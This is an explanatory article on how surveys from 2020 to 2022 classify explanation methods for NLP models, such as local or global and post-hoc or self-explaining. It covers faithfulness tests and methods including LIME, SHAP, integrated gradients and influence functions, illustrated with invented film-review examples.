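# How surveys classify explanation methods for language models: local or global, post-hoc or self-explaining

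## What do local, global, post-hoc and self-explaining mean?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, in tasks such as translation, question answering and sorting documents by topic or tone. Most current NLP systems are neural networks, which turn text into numbers and pass them through layers of arithmetic governed by millions or billions of learned weights. Nobody can tell from the weights why a network gave one answer and not another. Explanation methods are techniques for supplying that reason. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviewed more than 110 of them. Between 2020 and 2022, several surveys classified such methods, mainly by how much an explanation covers, when it is produced, and how much of the model the method requires access to.

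A small example helps to fix the vocabulary. Take a neural classifier that reads a short film review and outputs the probability that the review is favourable. Given "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", it outputs 0.90. (The classifier is invented, and so are all its numbers.)

A local explanation covers a single prediction, here the one for this review. It might give each word a score, with a large positive number for "superb", a small negative one for "thin" and roughly zero for "the". Researchers call this feature attribution. The scores hold only for this review, and "superb" could get a negative score in "a superb waste of two hours". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes the same point about images, where changing a single pixel may produce a very different map of important regions.

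A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves or computes across reviews. An example would be the finding that words after "but" count for about twice as much as words before it, which no single review could establish. Some definitions are stricter. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls a model globally interpretable when a person can follow the entire reasoning that leads to every possible outcome. By that standard, the finding about "but" is only part of a global explanation.

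The other axis is where the explanation comes from. A post-hoc explanation needs an extra step after the prediction or after training (surveys differ on which). For the film review, that step could start with making several hundred copies of the review, each with some words missing at random, and recording the classifier's probabilities for every copy. A simple weighted sum is then fitted to predict those probabilities from which words are present, and the weight on "superb" is used as its score. LIME, a well-known method from 2016, works roughly this way. The classifier never uses the weighted sum, which is a surrogate model, meaning a simpler model fitted to imitate the one that needs explaining.

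A self-explaining model gives its explanation as part of making the prediction. A simple example is a decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no tests. Suppose a tree did the classifier's job by first checking whether the review contains "superb". If it does, the tree checks for "waste", and if that word is absent, it outputs 0.90. The path the review took (has "superb", lacks "waste") is a local explanation, and the whole chart is a global one. Neither explanation needs further work, because the tree computes its output by following the path.

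| | Post-hoc | Self-explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Word scores from a weighted sum fitted to altered copies of one review | The path one review takes through a tree that makes the prediction |
| Global | A tree fitted to imitate the neural classifier over thousands of reviews | The whole of a tree that makes the predictions |

Trees appear in both columns of this table because a tree can either make the prediction itself (self-explaining) or imitate another model that does (post-hoc). *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020), whose four categories are the cells of the table, lists decision trees as global and self-explaining.

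Even a decision tree that makes its own predictions can be hard to understand. A full tree twelve tests deep has 4,096 end points. Anyone can check the twelve tests that one review passed through, but hardly anyone can keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton concluded that none of decision trees, rule lists or linear models is interpretable by nature, and that a very deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The term "self-explaining" therefore describes only where an explanation comes from, since a person's ability to understand it depends on its size.

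Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Lyu and colleagues call a method black-box if it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box if it also uses the model's internal structures and representations. The procedure with the altered copies is black-box, so it would work on a classifier that a company offers only through a website. A method that uses gradients (how fast the output changes as the numbers standing for a word change) is white-box because it needs access to the model's internals. Both methods are post-hoc, so the access a method needs is separate from when it produces the explanation. Many authors also use "black box" for the opaque model itself, regardless of how much access the explanation method has.

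### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation in any of these categories can be good or bad, in at least two senses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that authors often conflated the two and usually did not state which one they were aiming for.

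Lyu and colleagues distinguish faithful explanations from convincing ones with two extreme cases, which are easy to apply to the film review. A printout of every weight in the classifier would be perfectly faithful, because it leaves out nothing about how the model computes, but it would convince nobody because nobody could read it. In the second case, a human judge is asked which words make the review favourable and picks "superb", which is then presented as the classifier's explanation. Every reader would find this convincing, but the classifier played no part in producing it, so it would be only by luck if the classifier had in fact relied on "superb".

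Real explanations fall between these cases, where human intuition is a poor guide. Suppose "the" and "is" get the highest word scores. The scores may be wrong, or the classifier may actually rely on those words because of some accident in its training data. A person looking at the scores can't tell which. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement of an explanation's quality, because anyone who knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation.

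They are just as wary of testing whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that come with highlighted content words, and would do better at the task, but they would learn nothing true about how the model works. Such explanations can be useful in some settings, but they become dangerous when someone mistakes them for the model's actual reasoning, as a judge might when a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

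Guidotti and colleagues measure a surrogate's fidelity by comparing its outputs with the original model's. If a tree that imitates a neural classifier gives the same verdict on 940 of 1,000 reviews, its fidelity is 94%. (Its accuracy is measured by comparing its verdicts with the correct ones.) High fidelity is weaker evidence of how the original model works than it looks, because two systems can reach the same answers in different ways. Danilevsky and colleagues raise this concern about surrogate models generally, and Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which all return the same ordered list but use different steps.

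### The erasure test

If people can't judge faithfulness by eye, some test has to query the model. The usual choice is an erasure test: remove the words that an explanation marks as important and see how far the prediction moves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, gave the test its standard form. It applies to a rationale, a part of the input selected as sufficient for the prediction. Write x for the full review, r for the rationale, and p for the probability of the class that the model predicted on the full review. Then:

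comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the rationale is removed, and a high value is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, and a low value is better. Here are four candidate rationales for the film review, again with invented numbers and a starting probability of 0.90 for each.

| Rationale | p without it | Comprehensiveness | p with it alone | Sufficiency |
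|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| thin | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| acting, superb | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| but, superb | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

"Superb" does well on both measures, while "thin" fails on both. The negative comprehensiveness of "thin" means the classifier became more confident without the word, which would be very odd if the word were the reason for the favourable verdict.

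Many methods score every word without selecting any. For those, DeYoung and colleagues either keep the highest-scoring words, as many as human annotators marked on average in that dataset, or remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They applied the averaged version to one classifier of film reviews, with several ways of scoring its words. LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093. Attention weights, which set how much each word contributes when the network combines information across the text, reached 0.129 and 0.097. Random scores got 0.058 and 0.330. Both methods clearly beat chance, and LIME did better on comprehensiveness, but they hardly differed on sufficiency. Attention weights were more plausible, scoring 0.417 for agreement with the words people had marked against 0.280 for LIME, but they were not more faithful, at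 least by this test.

The test's main flaw is that it gives the model text unlike anything in its training, which researchers call out-of-distribution input. When "superb" is removed, the classifier receives the incomplete sentence "The plot is thin, but the acting is", and the probability falls to 0.30. Some of that fall may come from losing "superb" and some from the broken sentence, and the formula can't separate the two. Sufficiency has the same problem, since few reviews are a single word long.

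The obvious fixes have their own problems. A tester can replace the missing part with something neutral, but then the choice of filler matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work on images in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the filler. A tester can also retrain the model on inputs with parts removed, so that such inputs no longer differ from its training data. But this produces a different model, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that testing the retrained model no longer shows whether explanations of the deployed one are faithful. A third option is to weaken words in the input instead of deleting them. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses these "soft" versions of both measures alongside the originals and describes the soft versions as more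 robust.

Erasure also assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state but don't endorse. This is often untrue of language. In "a superb, wonderful film", either adjective might be enough for a favourable prediction. Deleting "superb" would then barely change the prediction, and an explanation that correctly included only that word would get a comprehensiveness score near zero.

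The two measures can contradict each other. In the table above, "but, superb" scores better than "acting, superb" on comprehensiveness (0.70 to 0.62), but "acting, superb" scores better on sufficiency (0.01 to 0.12, where lower is better). Both rationales have two words, so length doesn't explain the reversal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible for these two measures and a third. They conclude that picking a measure is a substantive choice, which a tester has to justify by what the explanation is for. That seems right. Removing "but" along with "superb" lowers the classifier's confidence more than removing "acting" does, while "but" adds nothing useful to "superb" when the two words stand alone, and it is reasonable to care about either fact. An erasure score is evidence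 about faithfulness under one reading of the word, and DeYoung and colleagues called how best to measure faithfulness an open question.

### Where the axes came from

The division by origin (post-hoc or self-explaining) is the older of the two in this literature. Lipton's paper, which covered machine learning in general, separated transparency (how the model works) from post-hoc explanation (what else users can learn from it). Transparency could apply to the whole model, its individual parts or the algorithm that trained it. Scope was not yet a separate division, and local explanations were only one variety of post-hoc explanation, alongside written explanations, visualisations and examples of similar cases. Lipton also described the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation as "not absolute", because some post-hoc techniques are meant to uncover what a model's parameters mean,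 which is also an aim of transparency.

Two years later, Guidotti and colleagues made scope a separate dimension. Their survey distinguishes explaining an existing opaque model from designing a transparent one. For an existing model, the task may be to imitate the whole model with a readable one, to explain a single outcome, or to inspect the model's behaviour, for instance by plotting how the output changes as one input varies. A transparent model may be interpretable locally or globally. These categories are the four cells of the first table above, except for inspection, which doesn't fit neatly.

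*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), a general survey, also drew both distinctions, and it separated methods that work on any model from methods tied to one type. Danilevsky and colleagues applied the two main distinctions to NLP, crediting them to these two surveys. Søgaard reviewed ten taxonomies and found that most separate local from global methods and intrinsic (self-explaining) from post-hoc ones, but argued that the further dimensions they add all lead to inconsistency or redundancy.

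## How did the surveys of 2020 to 2022 sort explanation methods?

At least five surveys of explanation methods for NLP appeared between 2020 and 2022. They draw on the same techniques and much the same vocabulary, but many of their categories differ because the surveys were written for different purposes.

### Fifty papers in four cells

Danilevsky and colleagues took the point of view of an end user who wants to know how a model arrived at a result. They searched the titles of papers from four major NLP conferences, held between 2013 and 2019, for words such as "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparent". The search returned 107 papers, and they dropped 57 that were on other topics. At least two reviewers classified each of the remaining 50, and more reviewers stepped in when they disagreed. A paper that spanned several categories got the label that fitted best.

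The reviewers sorted each paper into one of four categories by scope (local or global) and origin (post-hoc or self-explaining). They also recorded the technique it used to generate explanations. The counts below combine category and technique.

| Technique | Local self-explaining | Local post-hoc | Global post-hoc | Global self-explaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 22 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 29 |
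| Surrogate model | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Declarative induction | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Example-driven | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Provenance | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 50 |

Feature importance is another name for feature attribution. The weighted sum fitted to altered reviews is a typical surrogate model. In declarative induction, the system produces rules, a tree or a small program that a person can read. An example-driven explanation of the film review might be an earlier review, also favourable, that complained about the plot and praised the cast. Provenance means showing some or all of the steps behind an answer, which suits systems that answer a question by looking up several facts in turn.

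Seventy per cent of the papers are in one cell, which includes 22 that score parts of the input, often with attention weights, and six whose systems produce explanations such as rules or programs. These papers have little in common except that the explanation comes out of making the prediction. Anyone can run a program to check whether it gives the system's answer, but they can't check a list of word scores this way because the scores don't determine an answer.

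A program can be an incomplete explanation of a model's answer. Danilevsky and colleagues describe a system for maths word problems that shows the sequence of operations behind its answer, but not how it got those operations from the wording of the problem. Another system adds text describing the reasoning behind its formulas, so it explains more of the process. Both are local and self-explaining. The survey calls the amount of the process that an explanation accounts for its coverage. Provenance explanations tend to have more coverage than example-driven ones, which may have none. The survey leaves open whether a model that shows a program but hides how it produced that program should count as explainable.

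These labels don't show whether an explanation is faithful, and the 50 papers provided little evidence of it. Thirty-two evaluated their explanations informally or not at all. Informal evaluation typically meant discussing whether a few examples agreed with human intuition, which Jacovi and Goldberg reject as a test of faithfulness. Twelve papers compared explanations with reference data and nine asked people to judge them (some papers fall into more than one of these groups). Both methods mainly measure plausibility.

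Danilevsky and colleagues give two reasons why their survey has only four papers on global explanations. First, the survey covered explanations that justify predictions, which excluded work on a model's general behaviour. Second, researchers who use rules or decision trees seldom advertise them as explainable, because everyone takes that for granted. Danilevsky and colleagues thought this might be an oversight, since readable models would make a good test bed for ways of evaluating explanations.

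The team also put its classification on a website, which lists every category that applies to a paper, not just the main one. Qian, Danilevsky and colleagues (2021) presented the site in *XNLP* as a "living survey" that readers could help extend.

### Keeping one side of an axis

Two further surveys in 2021 each covered only one side of an axis. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) covered post-hoc methods, mainly for the sake of accountability. When a model has already caused harm, someone has to explain that model, and it is too late to build a more readable one. Post-hoc methods also suit industries such as banking, where quality checks come after a model is finished, and they can't make the model perform worse. Critics doubt that anyone can truthfully explain a model that wasn't designed to be explained. Madsen and colleagues call this concern valid,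 but reply that self-explaining models are difficult to build, usually suit only one task, and are rare in industry.

With origin fixed, they needed other ways to divide the methods. They arranged the methods in a large table whose rows are ten ways of communicating an explanation. The invented examples below show what each might look like for the film-review classifier.

| Level | Way of communicating | Example |
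|---|---|---|
| Local | Input features | "Superb" counted most towards the favourable verdict |
| Local | Adversarial examples | With "splendid" in place of "superb", the classifier calls the review unfavourable |
| Local | Influential examples | A training review that praised "superb acting" had the most effect on this prediction |
| Local | Counterfactuals | With "dreadful" in place of "superb", the classifier calls the review unfavourable |
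| Local | Natural language | "The strong acting makes up for the weak plot" |
| Class | Concepts | Talk of acting pushes reviews towards the favourable class |
| Global | Vocabulary | The classifier represents "superb" and "moving" by similar numbers |
| Global | Ensemble | Six reviews with their word scores, chosen to cover the words that matter most overall |
| Global | Linguistic information | The classifier's internal states distinguish adjectives from nouns |
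| Global | Rules | Changing "film" to "movie" flips 2% of verdicts |

Adversarial examples and counterfactuals both alter the input until the prediction changes, but only a counterfactual changes the correct answer. For example, a favourable review is still favourable if one of its words is replaced with "splendid", so a classifier that changes its prediction has made a mistake. If the replacement is "dreadful", the prediction should change.

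The table's columns show what information a method uses, roughly from least to most. Methods at one end only run the model. The columns after that cover methods that use the training data, gradients, the numbers that represent words, and all of the model's weights and operations, in that order. Methods at the far end are tied to one architecture, and Madsen and colleagues treat them as self-explaining and include them only for comparison.

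This makes model access a scale rather than a choice between black-box and white-box. In the row for input features, SHAP, which scores words by a rule from game theory for sharing out credit, only needs to run the model. LIME also uses the dataset. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty text to the real one, needs the model's internals, and attention weights exist only in models that have attention. The scale is useful because all four methods produce a score for each word, and readers can't tell from the scores alone how much access a method needed.

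The rows run from concrete at the top to abstract at the bottom, though Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this order is approximate. For instance, printing all of a model's weights would be a global explanation at the lowest possible level of abstraction. They argue that abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model less well.

The trade-off also has exceptions, including one in the survey's own table. The row for linguistic information includes behavioural probes, which are test inputs designed to expose a particular habit. One set checks whether a model takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to imply "The doctor paid the actor" just because the words overlap. On three kinds of misleading example like this, BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, scored 17%, 5% and 17%, against 83% on an ordinary test of the same task. According to the survey,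 faithfulness is generally not a concern here, since the test only runs the model. That is true of the scores, but the explanation that BERT relies on overlapping words is still an inference, though a well-supported one.

Their most original addition is a level between local and global, for explanations of a single output class. They argue that a local explanation is only anecdotal evidence about a model, while a global one can be too abstract to tie to anything in particular. It is sensible to ask an intermediate question, such as what makes a classifier label reviews favourable. So far the level contains only one method, which compares the probabilities a language model gives to "she" and "he" after "The nurse said that" and traces the bias to particular components of the network. Its inventors tested neither its faithfulness nor its usefulness to people. Outside NLP, *A Survey on Neural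 Network Interpretability* (2020) also includes an intermediate level, on a scale that runs from local through semi-local to global.

Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, cover only local methods. They reasoned that understanding a model's whole logic often requires a special kind of model or major changes to an existing one, whereas local methods apply more widely. They include both post-hoc and self-explaining methods but don't organise the survey around that difference. Their three main headings are feature importance, written explanations, and probing, which trains a small classifier to predict a property such as part of speech from a model's internal states. They divide feature importance into extracting rationales, altering the input, reading attention weights, and attribution methods, which are mostly gradient-based.

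This survey evaluates its categories more than the others do. Luo and colleagues assess methods for faithfulness, stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), comprehensibility and trustworthiness (whether users trust them). They describe written explanations as extremely easy to understand but with no formal guarantee of faithfulness. Probes read internal states directly, which the survey counts in favour of their faithfulness, but only specialists can follow the results. Among feature importance methods, those that extract rationales try to find short, connected phrases that anyone can read, while gradient scores fall on scattered words and are more useful to experts diagnosing a model.

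These ratings are provisional. One reason for caution is that two measures of faithfulness in the survey gave opposite results for LIME on the same dataset.

The survey's choice of which methods to cover is less convincing than its judgements. It is meant for users without expertise in machine learning, yet it includes probing, which it says is for researchers. Probing is also an odd method to call local, because a probe summarises many inputs. The survey leaves out counterfactual and example-based explanations on the grounds that NLP researchers had made only a few initial attempts at them, but Madsen and colleagues found enough work for a section on each.

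### Sorting by part of the model

In *On the Explainability of Natural Language Processing Deep Models*, El Zini and Awad (2022) aimed to cover more than explanations of individual predictions. They classify a method by how the explanation arises (by design or post-hoc), by what it explains, and by which models it works on (any model, or only certain types). They organise most of the survey by what a method explains, which they divide into three levels.

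The input level covers word embeddings, the lists of several hundred numbers that a network uses to represent words. A single position in a list usually means nothing to a person, so some researchers rebuild the lists to make each position stand for something recognisable. To test the result, they take the four words that rank highest on one position, add a word from the bottom half of the ranking, and ask people to pick the one that doesn't belong. El Zini and Awad compare four rebuilt embeddings, for which the judges' precision ranged from 42% to 92%.

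The processing level covers studies of what happens inside recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, and transformers, the design behind BERT and its successors. A typical finding is that BERT's early layers capture parts of speech, while deeper layers capture which expressions refer to the same thing. Explanations of single decisions, such as the word scores for the film review, belong to the output level.

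Results from different levels support different conclusions. If people can spot the intruder, they can make sense of an embedding, but that doesn't show that the film-review classifier used any of it to arrive at 0.90. El Zini and Awad similarly argue that a recurrent network's good performance on a grammatical test can show that it encodes some piece of grammar without making the network transparent.

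Their division by type of model adds less information. Every method they discuss at the input and processing levels works only on certain types of model, so the division separates methods only at the output level. Søgaard complained about this kind of redundancy.

El Zini and Awad also object to the 2020 survey's count of four global papers, and they cover more than 50 that they think it missed. The objection is partly fair, because a search of titles can easily miss a paper like *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, which appeared at one of the four conferences in 2017. But Danilevsky and colleagues were counting explanations of how a model reaches its predictions, and they deliberately excluded work on its general behaviour. Many of the 50 papers would therefore have been out of scope even if the search had found them, because El Zini and Awad were counting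 studies of what a model has learned.

At the output level, El Zini and Awad knew of only two works whose models explain individual decisions by design, whereas the earlier survey included 35 local self-explaining papers. Part of the difference is that El Zini and Awad discuss attention at the processing level and regard it as only partly interpretable. They attribute the shortage of self-explaining models to the cost of changing a large model's architecture and retraining it.

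*Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of deep networks in general, goes further in the same direction. It divides methods first by whether they explain weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations, and only then by whether they are intrinsic or post-hoc. The authors chose this order because they think engineers with a goal in mind usually care more about how a technique operates on a network than about whether it is applied during or after training. They acknowledge that the order sometimes separates related methods.

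### The schemes compared

*Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha, 2022) reuses the familiar divisions by scope, origin and type of model without adding a new scheme. It classes feature-based, causality-based and written explanations as local, and visualisation and probing as global.

The only new heading is "causality-based", which covers adversarial examples and counterfactuals. These show what a model would do if the input were different. Deleting a word and watching the prediction shows this too, and the survey notes the overlap with input perturbation and mentions a researcher who used SHAP to produce counterfactuals. The heading therefore marks a difference in emphasis more than in mechanism. The survey's summary table lists the same three papers under probing word embeddings and under adversarial examples, which looks like a copying error.

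| Survey | Scope of the survey | Axes | Leaves out | Purpose behind the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danilevsky and colleagues | 50 conference papers, 2013–2019 | Local or global; post-hoc or self-explaining; technique | Work on a model's general behaviour; papers without a suitable title | To help end users understand how a model reached a result |
| Madsen and colleagues | Post-hoc methods for neural networks | Local, class or global; way of communicating; information used | Self-explaining models, except as comparisons | Accountability for models already in use |
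| Luo and colleagues | Local methods, both post-hoc and self-explaining | Feature importance, written explanation or probing | Global methods; counterfactuals; example-based methods | To support non-experts with methods that apply to most models |
| El Zini and Awad | Embeddings, internal workings and decisions | By design or post-hoc; input, processing or output; any model or certain types | General methods that nobody had tested on language tasks | To include what models have learned as well as why they decide |
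| Choudhary and colleagues | Local and global methods | Local or global; inherent or post-hoc; any model or certain types; causal or not | Explanations by influential training examples | A general overview that brings in causal questions |

LIME is an easy case, and all five surveys treat it as a post-hoc way to explain one prediction, but they group it with different methods. Danilevsky and colleagues put it with other surrogate models, including one that covers a whole model. Luo and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues both put it under input perturbation, next to methods that remove words without fitting a second model. El Zini and Awad group it with other methods that work on any model. Madsen and colleagues put it in the same table row as gradient scores, which involve neither altered copies of the input nor a surrogate. Each grouping reflects something true about LIME, but only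 the heading "surrogate model" shows that the scores come from a second model.

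## What do the methods called post-hoc have in common?

"Post-hoc" means only that the explanation plays no part in the prediction, which is why all five surveys could agree that LIME is post-hoc. The film-review classifier would output 0.90 even if nobody asked for a reason, and a wrong explanation wouldn't change that output. The methods otherwise share very little. Some need only the classifier's outputs, some need its gradients, and some need the whole training set, and each fails in a different way.

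### Gradients and integrated gradients

For an output F and an input xᵢ, the gradient is ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each word's embedding has several hundred numbers, so a word has several hundred gradients. To get one score per word, researchers often multiply each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and add up the products. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses this method and keeps the score's sign, so a word can count for or against the prediction.

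Multiplying the gradient by the input can change which feature ranks higher. In a linear model, y = Σ wᵢxᵢ, the gradient for xᵢ is wᵢ, but its contribution to the output is wᵢxᵢ. An input of 50 with a weight of 0.1 contributes 5, while an input of 1 with a weight of 2 contributes 2, even though the second gradient is twenty times larger. Lyu and colleagues distinguish how responsive the output is to a feature from how much of the output the feature accounts for.

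Multiplying doesn't help when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, entirely because of x, but the gradient is 0, and 0 times 2 is still 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ (for text, a row of zeros in place of each embedding) to the real input x:

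IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the change in the output, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Computing them takes between 20 and 300 gradient calls.

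The method also has an out-of-distribution problem. Halfway along the path, every embedding is at half strength, which matches no text the network has processed. Researchers must also choose a baseline, much as they choose a filler in an erasure test.

Gradients are computed from a model's internals, but they don't show how the model works. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradients, even if they compute that output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that any attribution method must give two such networks the same attributions. Lyu and colleagues disagree, because the networks may reach the same outputs by different processes, as two sorting algorithms do.

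### LIME

LIME, as outlined earlier, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered copies of a text. Its inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, vary at random how many words each copy keeps, and they count copies closer to the original for more. The weight of a copy z of the text x is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a measure of distance between the two texts, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. If f(z) is the model's output for the copy z, they choose the weighted sum g that minimises

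Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

while using no more than K words.

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and linear classifiers that used at most ten words for any one product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on reviews of both books and DVDs. A simpler procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the output. These results are good evidence for LIME on small, readable models, which need explanation methods least. For other models, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

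LIME's explanations can also vary between runs because each run draws different altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting LIME's explanations involves several kinds of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

A single explanation says little about whether to trust a classifier in general, and nobody will read thousands. SP-LIME, from the same paper, picks a few that are worth reading. It begins with a table that has a row for each text and a column for each word, filled with the sizes of the LIME weights. A word's overall importance is the square root of its column total. SP-LIME then chooses texts one at a time, each time taking the one whose explanation adds the most importance in words not yet covered. If the first choice is a review explained by "superb" and "acting",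 a second review explained by the same two words adds nothing, but one explained by "dull" does. Finding the best possible set is computationally intractable for large collections, but this procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best coverage. (The surveys differ on whether a set of local explanations counts as a global one.)

Ribeiro and colleagues tried SP-LIME on a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from message headers, and 99% of the training posts containing that word were about atheism. A second version, trained without many of these words, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%). People without expertise in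 machine learning saw six posts with explanations from each version and had to say which version would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and more did so when SP-LIME had picked the posts than when the posts were random.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP also works from altered copies, but its scores are based on Shapley values, the game-theory rule for sharing out credit. If F is the set of all words in the text, S is a group of words that leaves out word i, and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present, the score for word i is

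φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every such group S. This is the same as adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that word i makes when it arrives.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this is the only way of giving each word a score to be summed that has three properties. The scores must add up to the model's output (together with a starting value), absent words must score zero, and a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context. LIME's scores are also meant to be summed, so LIME must break at least one of these rules whenever its scores differ from Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee trace the difference to LIME's closeness weights, which its inventors chose by judgement. They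 derived the weights that make the same kind of linear fit produce Shapley values. A copy that keeps k of M words has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M.

"The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" has nine words. This formula gives a weight of 0.111 to a copy that keeps either eight of them or just one, and a weight of 0.003 to a copy that keeps four. LIME would give the one-word copy very little weight because it is so far from the original, whereas SHAP relies heavily on the model's output for single words, even though they hardly resemble reviews.

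Computing Shapley values also requires deciding what it means for a word to be missing. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over inputs that share the remaining words. That average is hard to compute, so they usually assume that features are independent, although words in a sentence are not. The average also requires a collection of data, whereas LIME makes its copies from the review itself. For text, this is nearly the reverse of the access that Madsen and colleagues list for the two methods.

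### One sentence, three answers

Lyu and colleagues borrow a useful test case from earlier work: "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad". Suppose a classifier gives it a 0.95 probability of being unfavourable. Without "mediocre" the probability is 0.94, without "bad" it is 0.93, and without either word it is 0.40. (These numbers are invented, and the other words stay in place throughout.)

| Method | Score for "mediocre" | Score for "bad" |
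|---|---|---|
| Remove one word at a time | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Shapley values | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Removing one word at a time suggests that neither word matters, although together they account for nearly the whole verdict. Shapley values divide the effect between the words by averaging each word's contribution over the orders in which the words can be added. Adding "mediocre" first raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.93, but adding it after "bad" raises it only from 0.94 to 0.95. The Shapley value of "mediocre" is the average of these two increases, 0.53 and 0.01, which is 0.27.

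The LIME row assumes a weight of 1 for the full sentence, 0.5 for each copy missing one word and 0.1 for the copy missing both. Equal weights would give exactly the Shapley values, while almost no weight on the copy missing both words would give almost exactly the single-removal scores. Few readers of an explanation would think to ask about σ, the setting that controls these weights, but changing it can move LIME's scores from one of these results to the other.

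All of these scores are calculated correctly. Single removal measures how the output would change if only this word were removed, and Shapley values measure what the word adds on average across contexts. The problem is that both appear on the screen as the word's importance. A gradient would be a fourth kind of importance, and it can't be calculated from the four probabilities above because it depends on how the output responds to tiny changes in the embeddings.

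Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree too, even though both satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both. For inputs of 1 and 3, the output is 1. Integrated gradients attribute the full 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

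### Influence functions

The methods so far take the trained model as given and score the words of one input. Influence functions score the training examples instead. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to estimate how a prediction would change if a particular example had been missing from the training data. The exact answer would require retraining the model once for every example. Koh and Liang instead calculate what would happen if an example z counted very slightly more in training. That would shift the model's weights, and the shift would change the loss L, a measure of error, on the test input:

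influence of z on the test input = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the model's weights, and ∇L(test) is the same gradient for the test input. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how sharply that loss rises when the weights shift from their trained values. With n training examples, multiplying the influence by −1/n estimates the effect of removing z.

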